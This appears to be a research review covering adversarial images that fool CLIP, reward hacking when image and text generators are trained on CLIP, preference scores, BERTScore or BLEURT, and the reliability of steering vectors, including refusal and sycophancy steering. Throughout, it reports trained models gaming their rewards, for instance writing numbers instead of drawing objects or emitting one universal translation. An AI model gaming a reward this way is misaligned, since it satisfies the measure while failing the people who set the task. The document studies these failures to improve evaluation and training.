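In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023), Freiberger, Kun and colleagues searched for a single picture that matches many captions at once. They used the titles of ten famous paintings as captions and maximised the lowest of the ten cosines, so a high score required a match with every title.

The real paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own titles. The best artificial picture scored 0.54 or 0.55 with all ten titles, and people cannot recognise anything in it. A search that used only the scores, without gradients, still reached 0.32 to 0.38.

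They repeated this with category names from the ImageNet photo collection. One picture optimised for 25 names outscored 99.9% of the real photographs in those categories. It also outscored 87% of photographs in the other 975 categories, whose names the search had not used.

Freiberger and colleagues attribute the high scores to the modality gap, the separation between CLIP's image and text embeddings. As in the earlier toy model, a picture whose embedding leaves the image region can outscore any ordinary match. Its embedding is close to text embeddings in general, which would explain why it scores high with every title. In another run, the search started from a photograph and could change each pixel value by at most 15 steps out of 255. The result still looked like a photograph, but its embedding had a cosine similarity of only 0.29 with the original's.

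To test the explanation, the researchers moved each region a quarter of the way towards the other, which halved the gap. The picture that had beaten 99.9% of photographs now beat 3%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any change to a score could spoil a picture tuned to the old version. A fairer test is to search for a new picture using the modified score. That picture beat 63% of the photographs, so the gap probably accounts for part of the problem. We can't tell from this experiment whether the rest comes from the remaining half of the gap.

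A classifier trained to detect these pictures was 99% accurate, but its test pictures were made by the same procedure as its training pictures. Freiberger and colleagues found similar pictures that expose the same weakness in BLIP and SigLIP, two later models that also match images with text.

### Scoring the change instead of the picture

Gal, Patashnik and colleagues (2021) used the directional form of the CLIP score in *StyleGAN-NADA* to convert a generator from one kind of picture to another, for example from photographs to sketches. They kept one copy of the generator fixed, trained a second copy, and gave both the same code. Training aligned the change from the fixed copy's picture to the second copy's with the change from the source prompt to the target prompt.

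A small example shows why this gives fewer empty solutions than plain similarity. Suppose two original pictures have embeddings (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5), where the second entry records what makes each picture distinct. The target prompt and the change between the prompts both have the direction (1, 0). A good generator moves the pictures to (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), while a bad one turns both into the same picture at (1, 0).

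| Result | Plain similarity | Directional similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Two distinct pictures | 0.89 | 1 |
| The same picture twice | 1 | 0.89 |

Plain similarity favours a generator that always makes the same picture. The directional score penalises it, because getting from two different starting points to the same endpoint requires moving in different directions. Gal and colleagues also argue that the directional score makes hidden pixel patterns harder to exploit, since the generator would have to produce patterns that shift a huge variety of pictures in the same direction.

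The directional score is a cosine, which ignores length, so a barely visible change in the right direction scores as well as a complete one. The encoder's errors also affect the score. If CLIP treats a written word as the object it names, adding the word to the image counts as a change in the right direction.

### Writing the answer on the picture

CLIP can mistake a written word for the object it names. Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, photographed an apple and used CLIP to score several possible labels. CLIP assigned "Granny Smith" a probability of 85.6%. After they stuck a paper label handwritten with "iPod" on the apple, CLIP assigned "iPod" 99.7%.

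Recognising written words probably helped CLIP during training, because captions often repeat words that appear in the picture. The direction for "iPod" therefore responds to both the device and its written name. Unlike the hidden patterns in the dog picture, the lettering behind this confound is visible to anyone. It also stays legible when the image is shifted or recoloured, so averaging over altered copies should do little to prevent the confound.

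A generator can find this shortcut during training. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced DDPO. A diffusion model makes a picture by removing random noise in steps, and DDPO treats these steps as actions that lead to a reward. For one reward, LLaVA, a generative vision-language model, described the picture, and BERTScore, a measure of text similarity, compared the description with the prompt. When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write something resembling the number instead of drawing that many.

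LLaVA receives pictures through a CLIP encoder, so CLIP's sensitivity to written words may have contributed, but the reward was not a CLIP cosine similarity. DDPO also never uses the reward's gradient. It generates pictures, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This may protect against faint pixel patterns that raise the score, but not against shortcuts that the generator can find by chance.

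### From matching the words to pleasing people

Developers have increasingly trained generators on scores that predict human preferences. Researchers build such a score by having people choose between two pictures for the same prompt and training a model to score the chosen picture higher. PickScore and Human Preference Score (HPS) are fine-tuned versions of CLIP. Aesthetic Score instead adds a small network on top of CLIP's image embedding and does not use the prompt.

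These scores predict human choices better than plain CLIP does. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that CLIP agreed with people on 60.3% of pairs and HPS on 72.9%, where guessing would give 50%. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran a wider test on four collections, in which PickScore and the second version of HPS averaged about 70%. The best score in that test, which uses a larger vision-language model, averaged 75%, so even it disagreed with people about a quarter of the time.

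Text similarity and learned preference tend to fail in different ways. When Ba and colleagues trained a generator on CLIP similarity alone, its CLIP score rose 7.3% from a base of 0.29 after 400 steps, while two preference scores fell, HPS by 2.8% and another by 4.4%. The pictures seemed to match their prompts better but become less attractive, although some of the CLIP gain could be spurious.

Preference scores can go wrong in the opposite way, by rewarding attractive pictures of the wrong thing. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts its starting noise by following the score's gradient. Given the prompt "generate an image of a fly" and Aesthetic Score as the reward, the method produced a high-scoring picture with no fly in it. The reward didn't take the prompt into account, so this could happen without CLIP mistaking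 anything for a fly, and a more accurate aesthetic score would have the same problem. When Zhai and colleagues rewarded dark images instead, the same method produced almost black pictures that left out the white cat in the prompt.

### The marks that different rewards leave

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao et al., 2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro on several rewards and examined how each affected the pictures. Only one, HPS, was built on CLIP. Another used an object detector to check for the requested objects, and a third used a fine-tuned multimodal language model to judge whether the picture matched the prompt.

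Each reward pushed the generator towards what it measured. Training on HPS made backgrounds so vivid and colours so striking that pictures looked oversaturated and unreal, and scores for object placement and agreement with the prompt fell. Training on the detector or the language model produced plainer scenes centred on the requested objects, with less variety and realism.

With every reward, some pictures showed malformed objects or bodies, such as tennis rackets bent into impossible shapes, people with duplicate limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues then collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one sound picture and one faulty one, to check whether the scores could distinguish them. ImageReward in the table is another preference score, built on BLIP.

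| Score | Sound picture higher | Tie | Faulty picture higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| Language-model judge | 39 | 149 | 14 |

HPS did little better than chance, and Aesthetic Score did somewhat worse. The detector and the language model usually gave both pictures the same score, because a person with three arms still counts as a person. Training a generator on any of these rewards does little to discourage faults like this.

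Liu, Yang and colleagues found two other changes after training a generator for a long time on their own preference score. The generator added people to scenes whose prompts didn't mention any, and its pictures drifted towards animation when the prompt didn't ask for realism. They noticed that the score tended to be higher for pictures with people. This looks like a confound from the preference data, where such pictures may have won more often for other reasons. The score is built on a diffusion model rather than CLIP, so replacing CLIP would not remove this sort of failure.

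### What a drift penalty buys

The usual safeguard against reward hacking is a penalty on the generator's KL divergence from its original version. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, found that the penalty mostly delays hacking. The score rose more slowly with the penalty, but at equal scores the pictures had similar faults to those from a run without it. This comparison was by eye, but it agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that in language models the penalty acts much like stopping training early.

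Zhai and colleagues argue in *MIRA* that limiting changes to the starting noise is not enough, because a tiny change there can produce a very different picture. Their method penalises an estimate of how far the distribution of output pictures has moved. People preferred its pictures to those of the earlier gradient method in 80.3% of comparisons, but its pictures also had lower rewards. The comparison therefore does not show that the penalty would help at equal reward. Both findings fit the view that a drift penalty protects picture quality by giving up some reward.

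### Several rewards and an artefact detector

Combining rewards helps when one penalises the damage that another encourages. Liang and colleagues trained a generator on GenEval, an automatic check for the objects, counts and colours in the prompt. The generator drew the right objects but simplified or dropped the background. Adding HPS as a second reward kept the objects and restored richer scenes. With enough training, the generator could still come to rely on shortcuts, so the researchers recommend early stopping even with several rewards.

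Training on the combination also produced lower GenEval and HPS scores than training on each alone. In the larger generator, training on GenEval alone raised the GenEval score from 0.20 to 0.98, while training on GenEval, HPS and CLIP together raised it to 0.92. The HPS score reached 0.36 with HPS alone and 0.31 with the combination.

Average scores can rise even when few pictures improve on every score. Ba and colleagues therefore measure the share of pictures that beat the original generator's on all scores. With their method, 48% of pictures did so with two scores, but only 17% with four. The method sets a separate target for each prompt because some prompts allow much higher scores than others. It bases each target on the best combinations of scores among sample pictures.

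They argue that using the same target for all prompts causes reward hacking. But in the loss they print, the target is a constant from which the rewards are subtracted, so it doesn't affect the gradient. A better explanation for the reward hacking may be that training keeps pushing the score up after a prompt's pictures are as good as they can be, when only errors can raise it further. Giving each prompt its own target would help with that, and people preferred the method's pictures nearly 80% of the time.

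Hong and colleagues tried a more direct repair. They used about 200 labelled pictures to refine a question that asks a vision-language model whether a picture contains artefacts. The reward is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". This detector scored the sound picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs. The table shows how adding the detector to training affected realism, which GPT-4o rated from 0 to 1.

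| Reward in training | Smaller Janus-Pro | Larger Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| HPS and object detector | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| HPS and artefact detector | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| All three | 0.58 | 0.65 |

HPS on its own made the smaller generator's pictures more realistic and the larger one's less realistic. A flawed score can apparently improve a weak generator but harm a better one. A designer who tested the reward on the smaller model first would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the larger one.

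Adding the artefact detector helped both but somewhat lowered aesthetic ratings. The detector and the rater are both vision-language models, so they may overlook the same faults. The detector also ranked the faulty picture higher in 39 of the 202 pairs, and a generator trained for longer could learn to exploit such errors.

### Knowing when to stop

The score used in training is a poor signal for early stopping because it may keep rising. Liu, Yang and colleagues tracked PickScore without training on it. PickScore rose with the training reward at first, then stalled or fell as the unwanted people and the animated style appeared. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, HPS training began to collapse after about 1,200 of a planned 3,000 steps.

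Ba and colleagues partly automate the decision. A vision-language model compares new pictures with examples of early damage. When it detects a problem, training returns to an earlier checkpoint and drops the score responsible. They intervene early because the generator rarely recovers once the damage is obvious.

A held-out score can reveal only the faults that affect it. HPS could help detect when a generator has stopped producing backgrounds, but its 108 to 94 result on the artefact pairs suggests that it would miss many extra limbs. Designers also need to look at the pictures, especially the highest-scoring ones.

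## Can embedding similarity judge text?

Embedding similarity is a good measure of whether a text is about the right subject, but a much worse measure of whether it is correct. Training on it has improved some language models, mostly when the designers also added safeguards.

### Two ways to compare texts

The simpler embedding-based judge takes the cosine between whole-text embeddings, so a single vector has to represent all the details of a text, as a CLIP embedding does for the objects in a picture.

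BERTScore avoids this by keeping a separate embedding for every token. It pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text and averages the cosines. Write x₁ to xₘ for the embeddings of the reference's tokens and y₁ to yₙ for those of the output's tokens, all of length one. Then

recall = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

precision = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

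Recall drops when the output omits something from the reference, and precision drops when the output adds something. The embeddings are activations of a language model. Every token counts equally unless the user adds weights.

Even unrelated sentences can have high BERTScores, so users often subtract a baseline b, the average score of random pairs, and divide the result by 1 − b. If b is 0.8, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.75. This spreads the scores out but leaves their order unchanged.

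### A wrong answer of the right kind

Language models learn embeddings from the contexts in which words appear, and city names appear in similar contexts. Wang, Brahman and colleagues point out in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) that "New York City" and "Los Angeles" have high embedding similarity even though they are entirely different.

An invented example shows how this affects BERTScore. Suppose the reference answer is "They married in Los Angeles", and each city name counts as one token. "Los Angeles" has a cosine of 0.8 with the name of a different city and 0.9 with "LA". "They" and "their" have a cosine of 0.8, as do "married" and "wedding". Identical words have a cosine of 1, and "was", which has no good match, gets 0.5.

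| Output | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They married in New York City | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Their wedding was in LA | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

The wrong answer scores higher because it repeats the reference's wording and gets only one token wrong. In an otherwise identical answer of 100 tokens, the wrong city would lower the score by just 0.002. Thresholds and powers can't fix this, because they don't reverse the ranking of two answers.

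Reinforcement learning can also magnify tiny differences in score. GRPO, a common training algorithm, samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In its usual form, it divides each score's difference from that average by the group's standard deviation. If half the answers score 0.950 and the other half 0.948, the two halves count as +1 and −1, the same as if they had scored 0.9 and 0.1.

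### Numbers and spelling

Physical quantities make a good test of embedding similarity because the differences between them are known. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, embedded short phrases such as "5 meters" with 24 encoders, covering mass, distance, time and volume. They checked whether closer quantities had more similar embeddings, for example whether "2 meters" was more similar to "2.5 meters" than to "7 meters". On average the encoders ordered such pairs correctly 68% of the time, where chance is 50%, and the best encoder reached 75%. Size didn't help in the one encoder tested at three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, as all three versions scored between 69% and 70%.

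Many of the mistakes reflected how the text was spelled. Two popular encoders rated "2.5 meters" as more similar to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters". One of them gave "nine liters" a low similarity to volumes written in digits, including "9 liters".

To measure this, Opitz and Michail took 50 random whole numbers and 50 random decimals. They compared embedding similarity with closeness in value and with closeness in spelling, measured by how few edits turn one number into the other. Spelling predicted embedding similarity better than value did for 19 of the 24 encoders. Mixing the two kinds of number partly explains this, because a whole number and a long decimal look different whatever their values. But spelling was the better predictor for all 24 encoders among whole numbers alone, while value was better for nine among decimals alone.

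Opitz and Michail also tested whether the embeddings contain the right information but cosine obscures it. They fitted a linear regression to the absolute differences between the entries of two embeddings, which raised accuracy on held-out pairs only from 67% to 68%. But the regression treats each entry separately, so it could miss size if an encoder represented it along a direction that combined many entries. The test is therefore strong evidence against cosine but weaker evidence about what the embeddings contain. A judge that uses cosine is still a poor choice for checking doses or prices.

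### When counting shared words works as well

Wang and colleagues developed FLIP, a method for judging an answer without a reference answer. A small language model receives only the answer and predicts the instruction that led to it. The score is the similarity between the predicted instruction and the real one. For example, if the question is which animal symbolises the United States and the answer is "pandas", the model may predict a question about China.

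The table shows how often each of several similarity measures picked the best of four answers to a prompt, averaged over four small models. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| How FLIP compared the instructions | Best answer chosen |
|---|---|
| Shared words (F1) | 37.4% |
| BERTScore | 36.1% |
| Rating by a 32-billion-parameter model | 31.8% |
| Cosine of whole-text embeddings | 27.7% |

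Wang and colleagues suggest that instructions are short and depend on exact names, which embeddings blur. They also say that a good answer to one request can be a poor answer to another with a similar meaning. Their example is "List three causes of the French Revolution" and a request for an overview of the Revolution that focuses on its causes.

Counting words has only a small advantage over BERTScore, which was slightly ahead with one of the four models. Its advantage over whole-text embeddings is much larger, but those embeddings came from RoBERTa-Large, a language model not specially trained to compare texts. Parupudi found that most plain language models have crowded embeddings, so an encoder built for comparison might have done better. Even so, neither embedding method beat counting words, which is surprising because embeddings are supposed to capture meaning that word counts miss.

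### Training runs that worked

The best evidence for similarity rewards comes from translation between Tibetan and Chinese. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* trained a 4-billion-parameter model on this task. The model first imitated 5,000 example translations, then trained on about 90,000 more using GRPO and the thresholded cosine reward. For comparison, another copy imitated all the examples. In the table, BLEU measures how many short word sequences an output shares with the reference.

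| Training | BLEU | Similarity to reference | Chinese reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating 5,000 examples | 0.395 | 0.559 | – |
| The same, then similarity reward | 0.452 | 0.716 | 47.0 |
| Imitating all examples | 0.601 | 0.828 | 41.8 |

BLEU rose even though it was not part of the reward, which suggests that the translations improved. But plain imitation did better still, even on similarity. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, chose the imitation model's translations over the reward-trained model's by 59% to 34%. On a second task, writing headlines, it chose the reward-trained model's output by 51% to 35%. Copying the reference matters less for headlines because an article can have many good ones.

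The reward-trained model also forgot less of its Chinese, which the researchers attribute to rewarding meaning instead of exact wording. But the reward training used a learning rate 40 times lower and made one pass over its data instead of three, so smaller updates could also explain the difference.

Similarity alone was an unreliable reward. The encoder handles both Tibetan and Chinese, so a sentence that mixes them can score well, and the model often produced such sentences during training. The researchers added a second reward, a simple rule that checks which script the output uses.

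*Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* tested small GPT-2 models on five short tasks, such as giving antonyms and copying a text. The models learned almost nothing from a reward of 1 for exactly correct answers and 0 for all others, because they were hardly ever exactly right. The embedding reward gave partial credit for near misses, and the average reward rose on all five tasks.

These results are mainly reward curves, which would also rise if the models exploited the score. Antonyms are a risky case because "hot" and "cold" appear in similar contexts, so a model might earn a fair reward by repeating the input word. When the task was to turn positive sentences into negative ones, the reward jumped to about 0.4 and stayed there, while the model's outputs became almost deterministic. The model may have settled on one template, a kind of reward hacking that the paper lists as a risk.

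### A reward that taught almost nothing

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, trained a model to reconstruct a text from a single activation of a language model. The model wrote eight reconstructions of each text, and preference training then made the one with the highest reward more likely relative to the one with the lowest.

One reward was the BERTScore between the reconstruction and the original text. For the other rewards, a language model answered a question using only the reconstruction, then graded its own answer against the original. Some questions were about the gist and others about a detail. The table shows scores on 1,560 new texts.

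| Reward in preference training | BERTScore | Gist | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 |
| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 |
| Gist | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 |
| Detail | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 |

Training on BERTScore did little harm, but it didn't even raise BERTScore, so this was not reward hacking. The model had already learned to reproduce texts word for word, which may have left little room for improvement. The differences among the eight reconstructions may also have been too inconsistent to learn from.

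The gist and detail rewards look much better, but the model that gave the rewards also graded the final results, so some of the improvement could come from learning to produce text that this model scores highly. BERTScore fell when the graded content improved, so a designer who selected models by BERTScore would have rejected the ones with higher grades.

A second experiment is hard to interpret as evidence against BERTScore. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, trained a model to speak as film characters, using BERTScore as one of four rewards. The best weights gave an average rating of 73.1. Another run, with a weight of 1.2 for BERTScore and 1.0 for each other reward, reached 70.3. The researchers attribute the drop to too much emphasis on similarity to the reference answer. But BERTScore's share of the total weight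 was 28% in the better run and 29% in the worse one, so something else, perhaps chance, probably caused most of the drop.

### One translation for every sentence

Optimising a model against a learned text score can make the score useless. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained working translation models further on one automatic score at a time. Each model generated 12 candidate translations of each sentence, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

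BLEURT is a neural network trained to predict human ratings from a translation and a reference. After training on BLEURT, the English-to-German model translated 689 of 3,003 test sentences as the same garbled review praising a hotel's location and staff, and 386 more as a nearly identical one. Like the picture that matched ten paintings at once, this review scores high against unrelated references. BLEURT gives it 0.87 when the reference is "123" and 0.83 when the reference is "May the sunshine always be with you."

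The table shows how the English-to-German results changed. COMET and UniTE are also networks trained on human ratings, while BARTScore uses the probability a language model assigns to a text.

| Score used in training | Change in that score | Change in BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% |
| COMET | +13% | −15% |
| UniTE | +19% | −32% |
| BLEURT | +15% | −100% |
| BARTScore | +92% | −100% |

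BLEURT and BARTScore failed as training objectives for translation models. A German-to-English model trained on BARTScore produced long strings of "Mallorca!". BLEURT failed when models translated from English into German or Chinese, but not when they translated into English, so a designer who tested only translation into English could have missed the problem. Training on COMET raised UniTE scores and training on UniTE raised COMET scores, but both lowered BLEU. The models may have moved towards good paraphrases that share fewer words with the reference.

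The experiment did not break BERTScore, but its score rose by less than 1% and stopped improving after a few steps, so the metric was under little optimisation pressure. BERTScore's formula offers some protection because every token in the reference needs a similar token in the output, and no single sentence can closely match many different references. BLEURT has no such requirement and can give a high score to a text that has nothing to do with the reference.

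Yan and colleagues trace the hotel review to the translation data, which contained many similar reviews, so the model could easily produce such sentences. They suspect that related data also led BLEURT to score these sentences too highly. To fix this, they add information about individual words, either by continuing to train on the reference translations or by combining several scores. Word overlap also helped to repair the captions produced by training on CLIP's score.

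### When similarity is enough

Embedding similarity is a reasonable reward when the reference is nearly the only good answer, the model already writes sensible text, and training is light. The Tibetan translation run met all three conditions but still needed a rule against mixing languages. For open-ended questions, a single reference covers too few of the good answers, and a wrong answer that copies the reference's wording can score higher than a correct one worded differently.

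If a program can check the answer, the designer should use that check. In *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) trained a model to solve maths problems by writing short programs. They compared three sets of rewards, and the only set that didn't reward embedding similarity to a reference program gave the highest accuracy, 90% with up to 20 tries per problem. The other two sets added more rewards besides similarity, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of similarity.

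When no program can check the answer, a capable generative judge is usually the better choice because it can compare the facts in two texts directly, but a weak judge is no improvement. In the FLIP experiments, Wang and colleagues asked 13 models with at most 8 billion parameters to rate answers. The ratings identified the best of four answers only 17% of the time, which is below chance partly because ties counted as errors. FLIP reached 34.5% with the same models. Large commercial models used as ordinary judges reached 73% to 76% on questions about staying on topic.

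FLIP scored 27% on maths, hardly better than chance, probably because a wrong solution reveals the original problem as clearly as a right one. A model with 27 billion parameters that compared answers in pairs scored 59% on the maths questions.

Small models may therefore have useful information that is missing from their ratings. A probe could read some of it from their activations, as the probes in *Features as Rewards* did for factual errors.

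Before training on a similarity score, a designer can test whether it ranks correct paraphrases of a reference answer above copies of that answer with one name or number changed. If the altered copies score higher, even choosing the higher-scoring of two samples will sometimes favour the wrong answer.

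## Do steering vectors produce the concept they are named for?

On average, most steering vectors shift a model towards the behaviour they are named for. On individual inputs, they often have little effect or the opposite effect, and strong vectors damage the rest of the output.

### How to make one

The most common method uses pairs of texts that differ in whether they show the concept. To find a direction for preferring quick rewards, a researcher can take two copies of a question that offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. One copy ends with the letter for taking the 10 dollars, and the other with the letter for waiting. The researcher runs both copies through the model, reads the activation at the final letter in one layer, and subtracts the second activation from the first. The average of these differences over many questions is the steering vector. Braun used 250 pairs for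 each behaviour and layer 13 of the 32 layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat, a chatbot from Meta. The letter of the positive answer varies between questions so that the vector doesn't just represent the letter "B".

Suppose three pairs give the differences (2, 1), (3, −1) and (1, 0). Their average, (2, 0), is the steering vector v. If a new prompt produces the activation (1, 4), steering with a strength α of 1 changes it to (3, 4), and a strength of 3 changes it to (7, 4). A negative strength moves the activation away from the concept.

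Three other pairs have the differences (2, 4), (3, −5) and (1, 1), which also average to (2, 0). But the cosine between a difference and the steering vector averages 0.95 in the first set and only 0.56 in the second, so the vector summarises the second set much less well.

Braun traces steering vectors to 2022, when Subramani and colleagues used gradient descent to find vectors that made GPT-2 write chosen sentences. In 2023 Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, which instead subtracts the model's activations on one prompt from those on another. It needs only one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". At the end of that year, Panickssery and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition, which averages the differences over hundreds of pairs so that the peculiarities of any one pair matter less. It shifted seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in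 multiple-choice answers and free text. Also in 2023, Zou and colleagues coined the term "representation engineering" for the wider programme of reading concepts from activations and changing them.

### Effects that vary by input

The early results were mostly averages. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at individual inputs for 40 behaviours in two chatbots, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. For each question, they took the model's logit, or raw score, for the answer that shows the behaviour and subtracted its logit for the other answer. They measured this gap at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and called the slope of the best-fitting line the steerability. If the gap is −1 without steering and 0 at a strength of 1, the slope is about 1, and the probability of the intended answer, out of the two,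 rises from 27% to 50%.

The slopes varied widely within each behaviour. For many of the less steerable behaviours, nearly half the inputs had a negative slope, meaning the vector made the intended answer less likely on those inputs. A vector unrelated to the behaviour would also do this about half the time, so these vectors may contain little of the concept. But some behaviours had two separate clusters of inputs, which in some cases moved in opposite directions. This pattern looks more like the effect of a vector that represents something other than the intended concept.

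The vectors' effects also depended partly on the answer format. Tan and colleagues had balanced the positive answers between A and B, and between Yes and No, but for some behaviours the vector still worked much better when the positive answer was B, and for others when it was A. Balancing the examples removes a bias from the vector's average but doesn't make the model respond equally to the vector in both formats. These biases explained much of the variation in the vector's effect for some behaviours, but left most of it unexplained for others.

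The vectors generalised fairly well to new prompts, though their effects were usually smaller. When Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, the most steerable behaviours mostly stayed the most steerable, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Vectors also tended, weakly, to transfer better between prompts on which the unsteered model behaved similarly. This is inconvenient for designers, who usually want a vector for something the model doesn't already do.

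### Which vectors work

Braun tested 36 of these behaviours on Llama-2-7B-Chat. At a strength of 1, about a third of all test questions moved the wrong way, with a range from 3% to 50% for individual behaviours. (Any drop counts, however small.) Two properties of the training activations predicted success. The first is the agreement between the individual differences and their average, which was 0.95 and 0.56 in the invented example. The second is how well the vector separates the positive activations from the negative ones:

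d′ = distance between the two means along v / typical standard deviation along v

Behaviours that scored higher on either measure had larger effects and fewer inputs that moved the wrong way.

Braun then made vectors from seven types of prompt. Some added an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, some added five worked examples, and some left out the final answer. For the same behaviour, pairs of these vectors had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, so a few were almost perpendicular. The vectors had similar average effects and mostly succeeded and failed on the same behaviours. Their effects on individual questions agreed much less, and some were negatively correlated. Because nearly perpendicular vectors work about as well on average, it is hard to call any of them *the* direction for a behaviour.

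This experiment also casts doubt on whether agreement between the differences makes steering succeed. With instructions, the differences agreed much better and ten pairs were often enough for a stable vector, but the vectors steered no better. When instructions are used, each pair contains much the same contrast between two instructions, which would make the differences similar whether or not they capture the behaviour.

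Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested such predictors on six newer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and on 38 sets of multiple-choice questions. The best predictor was

signal-to-noise ratio = |v|² / (variance of positive activations + variance of negative activations)

where each variance is a sum over all entries. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76, which accounts for a little over half of the variation. Allowing for differences between datasets or layers barely lowered it.

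To find out why the ratio works, they built artificial activations from a known concept direction and random amounts of other features. When the ratio was higher, the average difference tended to be closer to the true direction (rank correlation 0.91). This suggests that many vectors fail because noisy examples give a poor estimate of the direction. But they built the artificial concept as a straight line, so the experiment doesn't test whether real behaviours are straight lines too.

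In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) applied the model's output step to the activations at each layer and measured how often the correct next word scored highest. This step normally turns only the final activation into a score for every token. Across 24 concept families with two possible answers each, a family's highest accuracy at any layer predicted its largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 on five models. Some of this correlation comes from concepts that scored near zero on both measures. Without them, it was about 0.5 on two of the models but at least 0.84 on the other three.

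A trained probe's accuracy did not predict which layers steering would work at. The probe classified the concept with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at early layers had no effect. Steering at the middle layer, a common choice, could also fail. Billa added a "Paris" vector to prompts about London in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Adding it at layer 13 had no effect, but when it was added at layer 22, the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

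High accuracy did not guarantee success either. In one family about odd and even numbers, the output step gave the correct word fairly often, but the steering vector barely changed the probability of "odd". When Billa passed the vector through the output step, "odd" ranked only 13,440th.

Late layers are close to the output, so a steering vector there may do little more than raise the score of one word. Billa's main tests require a single word, so they can't distinguish raising that word's score from producing a concept. In a separate demonstration, Billa steered refusal, a broader behaviour, at the middle layer.

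### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

A designer can also ask the model for the concept in a prompt. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared this with steering and fine-tuning in *AxBench*, using two sizes of Gemma 2 and 500 concepts for each layer they tested. A language model rated each output from 0 to 2 for the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0. They chose each method's strength on half of the instructions and scored the method on the other half.

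The detection column shows how often a text with the concept scored above a text without it, so 0.5 is chance. LoRA and LoReFT are fine-tuning methods that train only a small number of parameters. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions from unlabeled activations.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
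| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Average difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The average difference was the best detector in the test but steered poorly, and the probe steered even worse. When Wu and colleagues chose autoencoder directions by detection accuracy, the detection score rose to 0.917 but the steering score fell slightly to 0.157. ReFT-r1 steered much better because its training also favors directions that make the model write text containing the concept.

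Autoencoders have since done better. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched autoencoder directions to the topic tags on posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and kept the best matches. On Gemma-2-9B, these directions scored close to LoRA, but not to prompting. Better matching probably explains the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose the strength separately for each direction, but Wu and colleagues describe doing the same for each concept. The matching also makes the task easier, because Jørgensen and Hansen keep only the concepts for which they have found a promising direction, whereas AxBench requires a direction for a concept chosen in advance.

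In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), steering matched the target better than a written instruction did on at least five of seven question modes. How well prompting does against steering probably depends on how well an instruction can describe the target.

Most of these experiments use open models with at most 14 billion parameters. For a larger model, Billa cites Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, who found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that affected its behaviour.

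### What breaks as the strength grows

Raising α has much the same effect as raising optimisation pressure. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered outputs from three small models, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts. A judge model labelled each output as under-steered if the concept was missing, over-steered if the answer no longer addressed the prompt coherently, and successful otherwise. As α grew, under-steering fell and over-steering rose, so the success rate first rose and then fell.

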